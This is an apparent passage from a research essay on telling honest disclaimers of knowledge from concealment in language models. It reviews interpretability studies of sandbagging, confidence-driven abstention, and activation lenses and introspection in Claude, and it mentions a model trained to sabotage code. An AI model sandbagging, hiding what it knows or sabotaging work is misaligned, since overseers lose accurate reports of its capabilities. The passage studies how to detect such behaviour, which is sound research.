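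The most direct evidence comes from Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They found a direction in the activations that separates a model's honest state from its sandbagging state. Setting the activations to their honest value along that direction restored 94–101% of the lost performance in 11 password-locked models. A direction found on school science questions also worked on questions about dangerous biology and hacking. However, the directions for models told to sandbag and models fine-tuned to sandbag were nearly unrelated, and a direction from one kind of model didn't restore performance or detect sandbagging in the other. A detector built on models trained to lie might therefore miss a model that disclaims knowledge out of caution, even if the detector performed perfectly in testing.

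The censored Chinese models are a more natural case, although their developers also trained them to avoid particular subjects. For disclaimers, a closer case is the model that Cheng and colleagues taught to say when it didn't know. About 29% of its disclaimers were false by their strict standard. These came from the same cautious training as its disclaimers about questions it had always got wrong, so a fair test could use the first group as cases of hiding and the second as honest cases, though some labels would be wrong. At that rate of false disclaimers, the hypothetical method that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones would be right about 62% of the time when it flagged a disclaimer.

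## Whether the model had access to its own knowledge

In "Knowledge—By Examples" (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford described a student named Jean who feels certain that he doesn't know any English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he feels he is guessing but gets many right. This surprises him, and he concludes that he knew some history after all. His earlier denial now looks false, but it wasn't a lie, because he believed it.

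Radford thought that Jean knew the dates without believing them. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, and those who do may say that Jean didn't know the dates and that his denial was true. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave passers-by on a university campus a similar case, in which a student named Kate recites the date to a friend, goes blank in an exam a few hours later, and writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 people, 87% said that Kate knew the date, and of another 30, only 37% said that she believed it. If the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have said that she knew the date without believing it.

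If a model says it doesn't know who wrote *The Living Mountain* and then names Nan Shepherd when a researcher rewords the question, it may be in Jean's position, able to report the answer without recognising that it had it. On Radford's reading the disclaimer was false but sincere, and on the other reading it was true. No experiment can decide between the readings, because they differ only over what "know" means and not over what Jean could do or what he felt.

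However, an experiment might distinguish Jean from a student who felt sure of the dates but denied knowing them to get out of the exam. Asking again wouldn't distinguish them, because both would give the same dates later. They differ in the evidence each had about his own knowledge when he said he didn't know.

### What a signal of knowing would have to do

A model's counterpart to feeling sure would be a signal in its activations that is higher when it can answer a question than when it can't. Researchers should measure this signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its disclaimer, because a later measurement might only reflect the words "I don't know".

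The signal also has to control whether the model answers. Raising it should make the model answer more often, and lowering it should make the model abstain more often. A probe alone can't show this, because the model may not use the information the probe decodes. Once researchers find such a signal, the most suspicious claims of ignorance are those made when the signal is at a level where the model nearly always answers.

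### Confidence and abstention

Kumaran and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for a signal like this in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran a four-phase experiment using 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models couldn't abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it so that it matched how often the model was right on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

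The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how well text from a search matched it. The fitted relationship is roughly

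$$P(\text{abstain}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C - 0.77)/0.205}}$$

where *C* is the confidence. GPT-4o declined half the questions at a confidence of 77%, which would be the right threshold for a respondent that loses about 3.3 points for each wrong answer. But the curve is shallow. At 95% confidence, it predicts that GPT-4o would still decline about 29% of the questions. An abstention at high confidence is therefore fairly normal for this model and doesn't need a hidden motive to explain it.

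GPT-4o also declined many questions it could have got right. It had got about 60% of the questions it declined right in the first phase, compared with 69% of the questions it answered, assuming its accuracy on the answered questions was the same in both phases.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations along a confidence direction while it answered 500 questions. They had found this direction using 50 other questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly, by comparing 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the 500 questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

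This large effect may not come from confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing confidence in the answer with confidence in abstaining, so the direction may partly encode a preference for the fifth option. Adding the direction would then change the abstention rate even if Gemma didn't use its confidence to decide.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. However, their measure of the confidence shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain. Using a direction from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, would test this more cleanly.

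In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, but GPT-4o abstained much more often than instructed. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it would still abstain about half the time. Gemma mostly did not follow the first version of the instruction. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold.

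Kumaran and colleagues make a good case that something like confidence influences whether a model abstains, but in none of the abstentions they studied did the model say it didn't know the answer. In the second phase of their experiment, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, so choosing the fifth option could mean "none of these". In the fourth phase, choosing the fifth option meant asking a more knowledgeable model for advice.

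### How much the signal says about knowledge

A model's confidence can determine whether it abstains without reliably indicating what it knows. Gemma's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe on the activations just before the answer did no better, at 59%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's abstentions depend on its confidence and not on any special access to whether it is right. High confidence before a disclaimer would therefore be weak evidence that Gemma had the answer.

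The same caution applies to the steering results, which seem to show that low confidence made Gemma withhold right answers. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, or about 20 right answers per 100 questions. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right, or about 50 per 100. That is about 30 more right answers per 100 questions, but Gemma answered about 60 more questions to get them, so only about half of the extra answers were right.

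Guessing might produce nearly as many right answers. One question is about who received an engineering award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Someone who had never heard of the award could rule out Pauling, who died in 1994, and Golden Gate, which isn't a person, leaving a 50% chance of being right. If many of the questions are this easy to narrow down, the extra right answers are poor evidence that Gemma had been withholding facts it knew.

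### A false statement from a faulty gauge

Gemma probably knew the answers to some of the questions it declined under low-confidence steering. If it had said "I don't know" to one of these, the disclaimer would have been false. Steering doesn't remove anything from the weights, and Gemma would give the answer as soon as the researcher stopped steering, so the answer was reportable.

Gemma's claim not to know would still accurately report the signal. A driver whose fuel gauge reads empty may say the tank is empty when it is half full. The driver is wrong about the tank but has reported the gauge reading correctly, and someone who had tampered with the gauge could not fairly call the driver a liar. Gemma would be in the same position as the driver, as Jean was.

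If the researcher had left the signal alone and instructed Gemma to output "I don't know" whenever its confidence was below 99%, that answer at 90% confidence would misdescribe a signal that was working properly. Whether this is a lie depends on what the words mean in that conversation. If the user knows about the rule, "I don't know" only means that Gemma's confidence is below 99%.

The same distinction applies to models trained to be cautious. The training might weaken the signal on questions the model can answer, or it might leave the signal unchanged and raise the level required before the model answers. In the first case the false disclaimers would be honest mistakes, and in the second the model would be disregarding a signal that it had the answer. A researcher with copies of the model from before and after the training could compare the signal on questions that the earlier copy reliably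 got right. Because the training changes the weights, the researcher would have to locate the signal again in the later copy.

### Recognising a problem without acting on it

The link between a signal and what a model does can also be weak. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer unless the user gives a year. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified around 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

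Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing, but the evidence that the models knew is mixed. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 instead missed most of the ambiguous questions, identifying only 15–27% of them, and it called about 10% of the clear ones ambiguous. It was therefore only about two or three times as likely to call a question ambiguous when the question was ambiguous as when it was clear.

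A model could represent whether a question has an answer without using that information to decide whether to abstain. Suppose a probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but the model answers most of the unanswerable ones and declines a quarter of the answerable ones. If the probe scores the answerable questions the model declines as highly as those it answers, something else must be causing those abstentions.

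A signal that a question has an answer still wouldn't show that the model recognised what it knew. "Who wrote *The Living Mountain*?" has an answer whether or not the model has ever come across Nan Shepherd. The signal gives reason to doubt "This cannot be answered", but little reason to doubt "I don't know". To test a claim of ignorance, the researcher needs a signal that separates answerable questions the model can answer from those it can't.

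### Words a model is ready to say

Another approach is to check whether a model's activations contain the answer in a form the model could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model's activations tend to make it say, either immediately or later. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

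For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how much a small change in the activations at one token changes the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* is the activations, *t* is the token where the change occurs, and *t′* is the same token or a later one. To read new activations, the researchers multiply them by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally able to say, rather than what one prompt makes it say.

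Each token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction in the activations, and usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of these directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby". They also built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping in the inside part put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part.

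That difference arises partly because the lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words. A stronger result comes from questions that Claude could answer only by working out something it never wrote down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-space before it answered. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time. The J-space therefore affects Claude's reasoning as well as its choice of words.

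### Using a fact without being able to report it

Information can also affect what Claude writes without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

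The models that researchers trained to keep secrets may likewise have used a fact, such as the user's gender, through a process that did not affect their answers to questions about it.

Asking a question can also change what the J-space contains. In another experiment, Claude read text with lines of a fixed width. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the lines in about the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed Claude's answer.

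This makes answers to follow-up questions hard to interpret. If a model says it doesn't know something and a researcher then asks "Do you know who wrote it?", a correct "yes" may come from information that entered the J-space only because of that question. The same may be true of the models that ignored ambiguity when answering questions but recognised it when Su and Cardie asked about it.

### Looking for Shepherd's name

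Suppose the lens shows "Shepherd", the author's surname, near the top of its list just before Claude says it doesn't know who wrote *The Living Mountain*. Unlike with a probe, the researcher wouldn't have had to supply the name, and the lens picks out information that the model can put into words. But "Shepherd" is also an ordinary word for someone who works on Scottish hillsides, so a question about a mountain might bring the word up by association. The researcher should ask about invented books with similar titles and see whether the word appears as often.

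If it rarely does, the researcher could replace "Shepherd" with "Spark" in the J-space and then ask Claude for its best guess. If the guess changed from Nan Shepherd to Muriel Spark, that would show that Claude takes its answer from that part of the activations.

This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether the answer was available when the model abstained, but it doesn't quite test whether the model could have reported it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the J-space as "reportable", meaning that Claude can talk about concepts that are active in it at the time. A disclaimer can be false even if the name wasn't active, because a different wording might have activated it. Finding nothing with the lens is also weak evidence that the model lacked the name, since the basic version covers only single-token words.

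Even if the name appeared clearly in the lens's output, that wouldn't show that the model recognised it as the answer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens lists concepts without showing how the model connects them. "Shepherd" could be the answer, a candidate Claude had rejected, or one of several names it couldn't choose between. To show recognition, the name would have to appear with a signal of confidence that usually leads Claude to answer.

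With the most active contents of its J-space removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answers itself. Forced-choice tests may therefore detect knowledge that a model can use to choose between options but can't state.

### Can models report on their own states?

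A model needs some access to its own internal states to recognise what it knows. Researchers call this access introspection. Gurnee and colleagues tested for it by telling Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asking what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" to its activations while it was reading the question, Claude reported a thought about lightning. It named the planted concept in most trials.

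However, when the researchers planted no thought but started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected one, Claude's most likely next word was "elephant". The experiment is therefore better evidence that Claude can name a planted concept than that it can tell whether there is one. The second ability matters more for disclaimers of knowledge, because a model that names an author whenever someone insists that it has one in mind hasn't shown that it can tell knowledge from a guess.

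The confidence experiments also provide some evidence of introspection. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked how confident it was. This stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after taking calibrated confidence into account. The two measures were only loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, so the models' self-assessments seem to add information beyond the probabilities of their answers. But the self-assessments were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model could sincerely say it doesn't know because its self-assessment is low, even though its answer probabilities suggest that it does.

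Other results suggest models have inconsistent access to their own knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues describe research by Bogdan and Lindsey in which a model represented the same information differently depending on whether it concerned the person under discussion or someone mentioned earlier. When asked directly, the model could access the information only in the first form. Models also explain their abstentions poorly, often attributing them to a problem with the question even when it had an answer.

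If a model recognised that it was concealing something, its J-space might contain signs of this. Anthropic's summary of the J-space research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a model trained to sabotage code. Words such as "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of its replies, but not in an unmodified model's. They appeared even on ordinary coding requests with unremarkable replies, so they may reflect the model's general disposition rather than what it was doing in a given reply. A model with a habit of concealment might have the same words in its J-space even when it truthfully said "I don't know". To use the words as evidence about a particular disclaimer, a researcher would first have to check that they appear more often before that model's false disclaimers than before its true ones.
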